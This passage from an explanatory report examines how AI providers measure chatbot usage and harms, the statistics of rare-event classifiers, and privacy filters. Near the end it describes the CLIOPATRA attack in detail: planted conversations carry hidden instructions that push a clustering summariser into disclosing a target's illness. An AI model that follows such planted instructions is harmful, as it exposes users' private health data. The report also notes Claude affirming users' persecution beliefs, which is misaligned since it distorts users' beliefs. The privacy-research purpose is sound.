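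### Why these errors are hard to catch

A researcher who doubts a category would normally read some of the texts in it, but Clio's privacy rules prevent this in a research run. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. This can remove answers that look odd, but it may leave false answers that look plausible. Anthropic once removed an entire facet from the results it gave to a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

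Outside researchers could not revise their questions in the same way, since each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on the public dataset WildChat instead, where they could compare the answers with the transcripts. For each facet, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand. Claude's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote the prompts until all of them matched. Because they tuned the prompts on the same ten conversations, the perfect match shows only that the prompts fit those examples. Even on ten new conversations, Claude would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts on a question it answers correctly 75% of the time.

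They then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the answers did not all fall into one category. As a result, they changed three of the rating scales from five points to six, to discourage Claude from choosing the middle value by default. This made the answers more varied, but not necessarily more accurate. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check any of the labels against the Claude.ai conversations.

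Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. For example, a question about who would be harmed by a wrong answer might seem clear when most test conversations are stories and image prompts, but fail when someone pastes in a contract without saying whose it is.

A more direct solution would be to repeat the 2024 review for each new kind of judgement, with a few authorised reviewers reading a small sample of real conversations. This would show how often Claude's answers were right, but the people in the sample would lose some privacy.

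### What the clusters can support

Anthropic concludes that open-ended clusters cannot support strong claims about how common different harms are, and advises against treating the clusters as validated findings. If a cluster called "Gives overconfident medical advice" contains 2% of conversations, that is therefore weak evidence that 2% of Claude's conversations contain such advice.

A cluster is a good reason to investigate further. Clusters can reveal problems that nobody had thought to define, and they can help an analyst choose categories for a classifier, which is better than clustering for counting. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues similarly described Clio's results as a starting point that needs further validation before anyone bases a decision on it.

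## Counting predefined behaviours with classifiers

Clusters are a weak basis for estimating how common a behaviour is, so an analyst who wants a rate is better off using a classifier. The analyst defines the classifier's categories before looking at any conversations.

Because the categories do not change from run to run, an analyst can compare the share of conversations in each category across months. People can also label some of the conversations by hand to measure how often the classifier gets a category wrong. But for rare behaviours, even a very accurate classifier can give a count many times too high.

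### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. They left out business accounts, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. They also left out deleted conversations and banned accounts, which could greatly affect a count of misuse, though it hardly affects a count of recipe requests.

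Each message went through the same steps:

1. An internal tool called Privacy Filter, itself a language model, removed personal details.
2. Software attached up to ten earlier messages from the conversation and cut each message to 5,000 characters. The message "10 more" means nothing alone, but it is easy to classify if the user has just asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers.
3. GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered four questions: whether the message was for work, which of 24 topics it concerned, whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something, and which of 332 work activities it matched in O*NET, a US government database of occupations.
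4. The larger GPT-5 judged from what the user wrote next whether they seemed satisfied with the answer.

The researchers saw only the labels. For the work question, the model judged whether the message seemed "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". A request to rewrite an HR complaint counts as work, unlike a question about whether ice reduces pimples. By this measure, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The same model answered the same question about both months, so a change in the definition cannot explain the rise. The results were similar when the researchers allowed "uncertain" as a third answer.

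Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations, according to Anthropic. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users, but also note that the Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

Nobody could check the model's labels on private messages, so the researchers had people label conversations from the public WildChat dataset and compared their labels with the model's. The test used 149 conversations, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's method. Agreement among the human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.46 on the topic and only 0.13 on whether the user was satisfied. Such low agreement on satisfaction makes the human labels a poor standard for judging the model. OpenAI's finding that good interactions went from about three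 times as common as bad ones to more than four times is therefore much less secure than its finding about work. OpenAI also has not published the prompt for the satisfaction classifier, though the researchers did compare its labels with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The study also set a minimum group size of 100 users, which mattered most for its results on jobs and education. An outside vendor held public employment data for about 130,000 users in a data clean room, a system that runs approved calculations on two datasets without letting either party see the other's records. The vendor approved only code that returned groups of at least 100 people. If 99 users were anaesthesiologists, they would go into a broader group such as "medical professionals" or into one marked as suppressed. The same minimum applied to the work activities. A description of common uses loses little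 information this way, but the minimum could hide a rare harm completely.

### How Google and Microsoft assign categories

Google clusters first and classifies afterwards. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions from the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google Search and the Gemini API over two weeks in April 2026. After filters removed personal details, a classifier separated work-related interactions from the rest, and Gemini summarised each interaction. Software then grouped the summaries into about 550,000 clusters, averaging 27 interactions each.

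Gemini assigned each cluster a category from official US lists. The work categories consist of 1,016 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Another 456 categories cover activities outside work and come from the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their day. Gemini chose a broad category first, then narrower ones within it. As in Clio, software shuffled the options each time.

Every interaction in a cluster gets the cluster's category, even if it does not belong there. Google also discards clusters with fewer than 10 users before it assigns categories, so a question from an unusual trade is not counted unless it clusters with questions from at least nine other people. OpenAI labels each message first, so it can still count a rare activity under a broader category.

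To measure accuracy, Iscenko and colleagues had Gemini write conversations to fit known categories, then ran them through the same process. The classifier that separates work from non-work was right 93.7% of the time. For clusters of work conversations, Gemini chose the right one of 23 broad occupational groups 72% of the time, the right occupation 42% of the time and the right task 23% of the time. Random guessing would pick the right task about once in 19,000 attempts, but the task labels are still usually wrong, so they are not a reliable measure of how often people use Gemini for a particular task.

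Three human raters were much more generous. Shown real clusters with Gemini's labels, they judged 86% of the task labels reasonable, meaning that any mismatch was too small to distort the economic picture. Part of the difference comes from overlapping categories. The time-use survey separates building a Lego set with one's own child from building one with a visiting nephew, but someone asking for help rarely mentions which child it is. Part of the difference may come from showing the raters an answer first. When they chose a broad occupational group themselves, the majority choice matched Gemini's 85% of the time, but on another sample they approved 96% of Gemini's choices.

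The conversations written by Gemini may also have been unusually easy for Gemini to classify, as Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge. Because accuracy on tasks was low, they rely on broad categories and on whether a task appears at all, rather than how often. But a few misplaced clusters could make an unused task look used.

Microsoft uses two classifiers. The first picks out conversations about health and fitness, and the second assigns each of them one of 12 intents, such as asking about symptoms or understanding insurance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that general health information was the largest category, at 40.7% of these conversations. Another 18.9% were questions about the symptoms, test results or conditions of the user or someone they were asking for.

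The split between personal and general questions depends on how the classifier labels ambiguous ones. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may only be curious, and the classifier labels such questions as general information. If one in ten of the general questions were actually personal, the personal share would be 23% instead of 18.9%. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore suggest that their figure may be a lower bound. That holds only if the opposite error, such as labelling a nursing student's homework question as a personal worry, is less common. Clinicians labelled a sample of conversations and agreed with the classifier, but Microsoft published no score for that agreement, so readers cannot correct the shares.

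### Estimates of distress and disempowerment

Providers have used similar methods to count signs of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes estimates for three kinds of distress. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each looks like in a conversation and reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts. It calls the results initial.

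| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The message figure includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan, so the share of users who meet that broader definition is probably higher than 0.15%.

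Platformer calculated that 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The three groups cannot be added because some users show more than one kind of sign. The figures are based on signs in text, not diagnoses.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rate had stayed the same, 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

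*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used Clio to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs about reality, or if the user leaves moral judgements to Claude or hands over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In another, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

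The most common severe form of potential disempowerment was distortion of the user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues treat vulnerability as something that makes disempowerment more likely, not as a form of disempowerment.

The study measured potential for harm because transcripts rarely show the outcome, so its rate of severe potential is not a rate of actual harm. Some transcripts did show the outcome, including those of users who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say that it wasn't really them.

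Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from a different set of conversations, those in which users chose to rate an answer. The people who give feedback and their trust in AI may have changed during the year, so the researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular version of Claude. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a classifier that looks for dissatisfied users would miss many of them.

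### Why rare behaviours are hard to count

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 conversations there are 100 true cases, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 conversations. In total it flags 1,089 conversations, or 1.09%, which is about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of those flags are correct.

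The same classifier would do well on a common behaviour. If 30% of conversations were true cases, it would flag 27.7% of all conversations, and more than 97% of the flags would be right. Good results on topics such as writing or programming therefore don't guarantee that a provider can count suicidal users accurately. OpenAI compares its task in a footnote to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a stricter classifier would miss too many people at risk.

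False positives are also unlikely to be a random sample of ordinary conversations. A novelist writing a suicidal character, a nurse revising for an exam and a mother worried about her son may all use words that trigger a classifier.

If OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages is simply the share that its classifier flagged, the classifier wrongly flagged at most about one message in 10,000. But false positives could still account for nearly all of that figure. They could also account for nearly all of Anthropic's rate of just under one in 1,000 if specificity was only slightly above 99.9%. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it adjusted the estimates for errors.

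False positives can also distort measurements of how well a model responds. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent traffic. If a classifier selected those conversations and most of its flags were wrong, the estimate would mostly reflect how the model responds to people who were not in crisis.

### Correcting the count

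If sensitivity and specificity are known, an analyst can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Let $q$ be the flagged rate, $\pi$ the true prevalence, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The flags consist of the true cases that the classifier caught and the non-cases that it got wrong:

$$q = \pi \, Se + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

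Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of screening tests. In the example, $q$ is 0.01089, so the numerator is 0.00089 and the denominator is 0.89. The result is 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct.

The analyst has to know the specificity very precisely, which is difficult. In the table, the flagged rate stays at 1.089% and the sensitivity at 90%, and only the assumed specificity changes.

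| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% (impossible) |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.2% | 0.32% |

Taking the specificity as 99.2% instead of 99% roughly triples the estimate, while taking it as 98.9% makes the estimate negative. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Estimating a specificity of about 99% to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 38,000 labelled non-cases. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 149 non-cases could still have a true specificity as low as 98%. Researchers also need to measure specificity on conversations similar to the ones they want to classify. A classifier for suicidal thoughts might do worse on WildChat than on ordinary traffic, because WildChat contains more fiction.

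Checking the flags directly takes far less reading. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations chosen at random and found that 8% were true cases, they could estimate prevalence by multiplying that share by the flagged rate and dividing by the sensitivity. In the example, the estimate would be between about 0.08% and 0.12%. This method does not require a separate estimate of specificity, but people must read some of the most sensitive conversations a provider holds.

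The reviewers would still need to know how many cases the classifier missed. In the example, the 10 missed cases are scattered among 98,911 unflagged conversations, so someone reading those at random would find about one in every 10,000. Analysts can instead test sensitivity on invented conversations, but real people may express distress less clearly than invented people do.

Errors can matter for common categories too. Iscenko and colleagues classed 14% of conversational use as work. Their classifier was 93.7% accurate on a test set that was half work and half non-work, so that figure is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If both were 93.7%, the corrected share would be about 9%. It would be 16% if all the errors were missed work conversations, and less than 2% if they were all false positives. The test conversations were deliberately messy, so the error rate on real conversations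 may well be lower, but readers need sensitivity and specificity separately to correct the count.

Errors also hide changes over time. If the true prevalence in the example doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, an 8% increase that a reader might reasonably ignore. A similar increase could occur because more people were writing crime stories, so even a steady rise in flags needs checking before anyone treats it as a rise in the behaviour.

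### Messages, conversations and weekly users

The published rate also depends on whether the analyst counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose that 1,000 people each have four conversations and send 25 messages in a week. Two of these people show signs of distress, each in one conversation and five messages. The rate is then 0.2% of users, 0.05% of conversations or 0.04% of messages. All three figures are correct, so a company that wanted to sound reassuring could publish only the lowest.

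In OpenAI's figures, the share of users who show signs of emotional attachment is five times the share of messages that do. If these users send as many messages as other people, about one in five of their messages shows the signs. If they send far more, as seems likely for people attached to a chatbot, that fraction is smaller. The user figure is more useful for estimating how many people might need help, and the message figure for estimating how often the model has to respond to such a message.

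The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If the same people show signs every week, the monthly share will be about the same as the weekly one, but it could be up to four times as high if different people do each week. OpenAI's weekly rates therefore cannot show how many people are ever affected.

Counting users can multiply false positives. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly count about 0.26% of users each week, more than any of the rates OpenAI published. Real errors tend to cluster in the same users, so the true effect would be smaller. For example, a novelist may trigger the classifier 50 times and still count as one user.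 A provider can reduce the effect further by requiring several flagged messages, or by having a stronger model read the whole conversation. In its post, OpenAI doesn't explain how it got from messages to users.

Conversations are also an awkward unit to count, because some people keep one going for months and use it for everything. Partly for this reason, Chatterji and colleagues classified single messages with some context. But they drew one message from each conversation regardless of its length, and the weights they describe adjust for the total number of messages sent each day, not for the length of each conversation. Long conversations therefore seem to be underrepresented relative to their share of messages. This would matter most for behaviours that develop slowly, such as emotional reliance.

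Google's data mix two units. Google counts a ten-turn exchange in the Gemini app as one interaction but records each API request separately, so the same exchange in a product built on the API could count as ten.

Some harms extend beyond any of these units. A user's dependence on a model may be clear from months of daily conversations even if no single conversation looks unusual. Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one transcript at a time, so they could not tell how many people were involved. A thousand conversations with severe disempowerment potential might come from 1,000 people with one conversation each, or from 20 people with 50 each.

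## Layered privacy filters and the attacks on them

Privacy restrictions like the one that limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts make studies less informative, and they benefit users only if they work. In a research run, Clio relies on four layers of filtering. Anthropic tested the layers in 2024 and found no private information in the final output. In 2026 outside researchers built their own copy of Clio, planted conversations in its data, and got it to reveal the illnesses of invented patients.

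### The four layers

Suppose a woman of 34 tells Claude her name, her town and her employer, and says she has felt dizzy since her doctor changed her epilepsy medication. Her conversation passes through the layers in this order:

1. **Conversation summary.** The prompt tells a small model to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns. The summary might describe a request for advice on dizziness after a change in epilepsy medication.
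2. **Aggregation threshold.** Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It checks both because one person can have hundreds of conversations.
3. **Cluster description.** Tamkin and colleagues state that the model that writes the titles and descriptions also has instructions to leave out private information. The prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction, although the printed version omits some requirements that vary by facet.
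4. **Audit.** Claude reads each title and description and rates it from 1 (could identify an individual or a small group) to 5 (contains nothing identifying). Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2. A 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which Anthropic accepts.

Anthropic's definition of private information covers individuals as well as small groups and organisations, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. But the auditor rates how identifiable a description is, not how sensitive it is. An example answer in its prompt gives a 5 to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts because nothing in it points to a particular person.

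### The test on 5,000 conversations

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages (a table in the paper lists 25,000). About 10% of the raw conversations were rated 1 or 2, which counts as containing private information. Summarization, the first layer, cut that share to about 1.5%. Almost all the cluster descriptions were rated 5, and the rest were rated 4.

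This result is good evidence that private details from ordinary conversations seldom reach the analyst, but it can't rule out occasional leaks. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in Anthropic's cost estimate, the test covered only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

The test also relied on the auditor to measure leaks, so it could not detect any kind of leak that the auditor overlooks. Tamkin and colleagues checked the auditor separately on 1,237 cluster descriptions. They took 607 from a real Clio run and made the other 630 by inserting fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The auditor classified 98% correctly. But an auditor that is very good at spotting names could still miss a combination of age, sex and symptom that would let an acquaintance identify someone.

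Several layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. If four layers each missed one leak in ten, independently of the others, only one leak in 10,000 would get past all of them. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures may be correlated across Clio's stages. Three of its layers use Claude models, and when one Claude model wrongly classifies a detail as harmless, another will often do the same.

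### k-anonymity

The aggregation threshold resembles k-anonymity, a standard that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002 for releasing tables of personal records. An outsider could match some columns in such a table, such as age, sex and district, to other information. The table is k-anonymous if each row shares its combination of values in those columns with at least k − 1 other rows.

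In a hospital table with k = 5, someone looking for a neighbour, a man in his forties from the north of the city, finds at least five matching rows and cannot tell which one is his. This protection has well-known gaps. If all the matching men have diabetes, the searcher learns that the neighbour has it too. And if exactly five rows match and the searcher added four of them, the fifth must be the neighbour's.

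Clio lacks even the protection that k-anonymity gives. In a k-anonymous table, the rows in a group are identical in the identifying columns, which anyone can check. The conversations in a Clio cluster are only similar, and the published result is free text written by a model. The model can include a detail that occurs in just one of the 50 summaries it reads. Tamkin and colleagues say k-anonymity and differential privacy are difficult to apply to such rich descriptions, and they rely on testing instead.

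Published counts can also reveal a suppressed group. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which frustration was low in 70% and medium in 29%, so the one remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it lets someone learn something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

### Planted secrets in quoted summaries

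One way to test for leaks is to plant secrets in the data and look for them in the output. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 3,000 invented one-message conversations on 24 topics. About 60% contained a "canary", a made-up email address, phone number, street address or unusual phrase. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters with k-means and summarised each by quoting example messages from it.

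Canaries appeared word for word in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96%). Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) leaked, because a summary quotes only a few messages. Publishing such summaries would therefore almost certainly expose someone, even though each user's risk was fairly low.

Mehta then withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete text that looked like an email address, a phone number, a ZIP code or a canary. No canaries leaked after that. The defence also cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32.

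The result of zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the deletion software had patterns for the strings Mehta had planted. Mehta also did not test the software and the threshold separately, so the threshold may have contributed little. Mehta notes that pattern matching misses descriptions such as a developer from a named town who posted about a startup on a certain date.

Clio paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often Clio leaks. The result matters more to a deployer that wants to quote a few typical customer messages in a report.

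### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA*, a March 2026 paper by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz, challenged Clio more directly. The three work at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, and they later revised the paper for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. They attacked a version of Clio that they had built from Anthropic's published description, so no real user's data was at risk.

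The attacker in their threat model is an outsider who wants to learn which disease a particular person has discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from social media or a mutual friend, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. They can open several accounts and experiment with the models Clio uses, and they know the minimum cluster size. The researchers set this minimum at 50. Anthropic has not published Clio's actual minimum, but the smallest cluster in a screenshot of Clio contained 51 conversations.

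To read the results, the attacker needs either published cluster descriptions or a curious employee who can see them. In August 2026, Anthropic published the clusters from three outside studies, which made an insider less necessary.

The attacker plants 49 copies of a conversation that mentions the known facts about the target. Hidden instructions in the copies are meant to get them through the summary step nearly unchanged, place them close to the target's conversation, and make the model that describes the cluster include any medical history it finds. If the target's conversation joins the copies, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes it. Otherwise, the cluster is too small and Clio drops it. The attacker can therefore use the threshold, which is meant to hide the target in a crowd, to help detect whether the target is there.

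In *Research highlight*, privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines calls this a new take on an old attack. Specialists had known for decades that k-anonymity fails against attackers who can add their own records to the data. He notes that the 2024 Clio paper did not consider this possibility.

### What the attack extracted

The researchers used Claude to help write 100 target conversations about realistic but invented patients. They mixed each target and the planted copies into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, then ran Clio with models from four families. They compared the attacker's accuracy with that of a guess at the disease based only on the known facts, without any output from Clio. That guess is right 22% of the time with one known symptom and 50% with five.

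| 1,000 conversations | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symptom: planted copies joined the target's cluster | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| One symptom: attacker named the disease (guessing alone: 22%) | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Five symptoms: attacker named the disease (guessing alone: 50%) | 93% | 71% | 60% | 63% |
| Five symptoms: attacker named it with confidence | 77% | 37% | 23% | 26% |

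In the one-symptom results, another model read the cluster descriptions for the attacker. In the five-symptom results, the attacker used a simple text search. An attacker who found nothing useful guessed, except in the last row, where they abstained.

The two headline figures in *CLIOPATRA* come from different settings. The 39% is for Claude models with one known symptom and includes correct guesses. The "up to 65%" is for Qwen, also with one known symptom, but counts only confident answers, excluding the 35% of targets for which the attacker abstained. The claim of nearly 100% success is for Qwen with five known symptoms.

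The confident answers are a better measure of what Clio leaks than the overall score, because an attacker can do more harm with a few certain answers than with many uncertain ones. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker found the disease in the output for 26 of the 100 targets and guessed for the other 74. About half the guesses were right, which brought the overall score to 63%. The confident answers were always or nearly always correct.

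The attack gets much weaker as the dataset grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to be grouped with the target. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker made confident extractions for 26 of 100 targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, and abstained on the rest. With only 100 targets, the last figure is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

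The first layer let personal details through even without an attack. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries of the target conversations mentioned the disease in 49% of cases, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. These rates are far above the 1.5% in Anthropic's test, partly because every target conversation was medical and partly because Anthropic's auditor does not count a disease or an age alone as identifying.

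The researchers also tested a different kind of secret, a random 24-character access key. They put one in each of 100 invented requests for help building an app, and recovered 56 of the keys with Claude models. The danger to ordinary users is probably lower than this result suggests, because the invented requests asked for the key to appear unaltered.

The copy of Clio may also have been easier to attack than the original. It used the published prompt for describing clusters, which has no explicit instruction to leave out private details. If the prompt Anthropic actually uses has one, some of these leaks might not have occurred. However, the researchers used simple templates for their planted text and expect better wording to work more often.

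### Why the auditor missed the leaks

The attack tests left out Clio's last layer, the auditor, so the researchers then ran it on the clusters from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. There were 163 of these across the four model families, all from runs with 1,000 conversations and five known symptoms. The auditor flagged none of them and gave 57.7% the top rating. Switching to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not help.

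A rating of 3 or higher is defensible on the auditor's scale, because a description of a woman of a certain age with a common illness could fit thousands of people. The auditor's explanations mention the lack of names and locations and describe age and gender as common demographic information. But the description doesn't reveal that someone has planted 49 of the 50 conversations and is looking for a particular woman, so even a more capable model could not detect this from the same description.

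Because human reviewers might notice an oddly specific age in a cluster description, the researchers made a second version of the attack, meant to replace the target's age and gender in the description with a number known only to the attacker. With Claude models, age or gender still appeared in 18% of the relevant descriptions, down from 100%, and the attack worked about as well as before (64%, compared with 63%). The researchers did not test whether reviewers would find the unexplained number suspicious.

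There is some dispute over whether these results count as leaks, since Clio's prompts mention names and addresses but not diseases. *CLIOPATRA* argues that Anthropic's promise of privacy is much broader than the examples in Clio's prompts. Anthropic's later threat model supports this reading, because the harms it lists include inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition.

### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial audit

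Anthropic published that threat model in August 2026, along with the results of an outside audit. It lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, identifiable group
- linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity

The attacker in this model is a competent outsider who wants to re-identify someone using only published data. Anthropic assumes this person knows how Clio works, has the best available AI models and can use any information the public could reasonably obtain. Access to AI models matters because they can do much of the searching. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents re-identified participants in a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released in December 2025.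 Those were full transcripts, though, and cluster descriptions give an agent much less to search for.

An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters little if the cluster is about swimming, but it is serious if the cluster is about ending a relationship.

Assuming that an attacker has only public information excludes some likely attackers, such as a former partner, relative or manager who may know about symptoms that have never appeared online. *CLIOPATRA* explicitly includes knowledge gained in person or through friends.

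For the audit, Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the threat model and the clusters from its three outside studies. The lab mainly studies systems from an attacker's point of view. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. According to Anthropic, they did not re-identify anyone and found no violation of the threat model.

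They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many people use the same tool, its instructions recur in their conversations, and distinctive phrases can end up in the cluster's description. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation, because it reveals nothing about any identifiable user. But it shows that repeated text can pass through all the layers in a real run, and the planted conversations in *CLIOPATRA* depend on the same weakness.

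In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, change how Clio writes descriptions, and test future releases against the auditors' linking method before publishing them. The higher minimums will also hide more of the rare behaviours that safety researchers look for.

The audit and the attack tested different things, so their results are compatible. The Imperial researchers received finished clusters of conversations from months earlier, so they could not plant anything in them. Anthropic staff had also read every description and removed or edited a few percent. The audit is therefore evidence about what an outsider can learn from one reviewed release, but little evidence about what someone who prepares in advance can learn.

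### Whether planted conversations are practical

Anthropic considered planted conversations in its threat model and concluded that the attack is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know when to plant the conversations or what question the study would ask, because Anthropic publishes both only afterwards. The conversations would then have to be picked in a random sample from a very large amount of traffic, form a tight enough cluster to meet the minimums, and get past automated and human review.

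Secrecy about timing and questions is a real obstacle for attackers, but the experiments did not include it. The researchers knew that the facet was the user's overall request and wrote their planted text to suit it. Secrecy about timing protects users less when sampling is continuous, as it now is for some conversations in the Anthropic Economic Index.

*CLIOPATRA* argues that an attacker can overcome sampling by planting more copies and abstaining when the attack fails. If Anthropic sampled 1% of conversations, planting about 4,900 copies would put 49 in the sample on average. But a target with one relevant conversation would still have a 99% chance of being left out, however many copies the attacker planted. The paper's experiments skipped sampling for targets and added every one to the data directly.

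Opening enough accounts is more feasible. *CLIOPATRA* points out that Clio has uncovered networks of automated accounts, and cites Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that malicious actors insert conversations in bulk. Anthropic caught the people responsible in these cases, so an attacker would run some risk of losing the accounts before a study began. *CLIOPATRA* adds that an attacker could reword each copy to get around software that removes duplicates.

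The planned increase in minimum cluster size should make the attack harder in two ways. With a minimum of 500, the attacker would need 499 surviving copies instead of 49. And if Clio still describes each cluster from 50 randomly chosen summaries, the target's summary would be among them only one time in ten. In the experiments, the minimum and the number of summaries were both 50, so the target's summary was always included.

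An attacker seems unlikely to be able to expose a chosen person in Anthropic's own studies. The three outside studies used about 250,000 conversations each, more than any of the experiments. The researchers respond that privacy should be judged by the worst case, and that exposing even a handful of people is a serious breach. They consider Clio-like systems inherently unsafe with 1,000 or 10,000 conversations. A deployer that clusters a few thousand of its own customers' chats is much closer to that scale than Anthropic is, and may have no outside auditors.

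Desfontaines accepts that sampling and restricted access may have made Clio safe enough in practice, but objects that Anthropic's 2024 privacy analysis did not rely on either. The analysis presented the design as private in itself, which could encourage others to use it without those protections. In the same experiments, differential privacy made the attack less reliable but also made the results less useful.

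The paper also outlines possible attacks on the systems that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use for their usage studies, but does not test them. Because OpenAI's categories are fixed, a model cannot write out a patient's history in them. An attacker could still use fake accounts to reach OpenAI's minimum of 100 users, and might then work out how the system had labelled one person.

### Group privacy

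A published pattern can harm a community even if nobody can identify any of its members. Suppose an analysis found that speakers of a minority language were unusually likely to ask how to leave their religion. The finding might rest on thousands of accounts and contain no names, so it would pass all of Clio's layers. A hostile government could still use it to justify watching everyone who speaks the language, including people who have never used Claude.

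Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which researchers call a violation of group privacy. Aggregation thresholds don't prevent it, because a larger cluster makes the claim about the group more credible. They also listed the lack of geographic analysis as a safeguard against misuse, but the Economic Index's country figures have since weakened that safeguard. Even in 2024, Clio could compare topics across languages, which can reveal almost as much when most speakers of a language live in one region.

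Anthropic's threat model covers only small groups, such as a single recognisable religious congregation. It treats patterns among larger groups as a legitimate subject of research, such as the finding that some Claude users are looking for jobs. Suppressing every finding of that kind would leave little to study. But few people would want to punish job seekers, so they are a poor guide to the harder cases. A damaging claim about a persecuted minority is no safer when that minority numbers in the millions.

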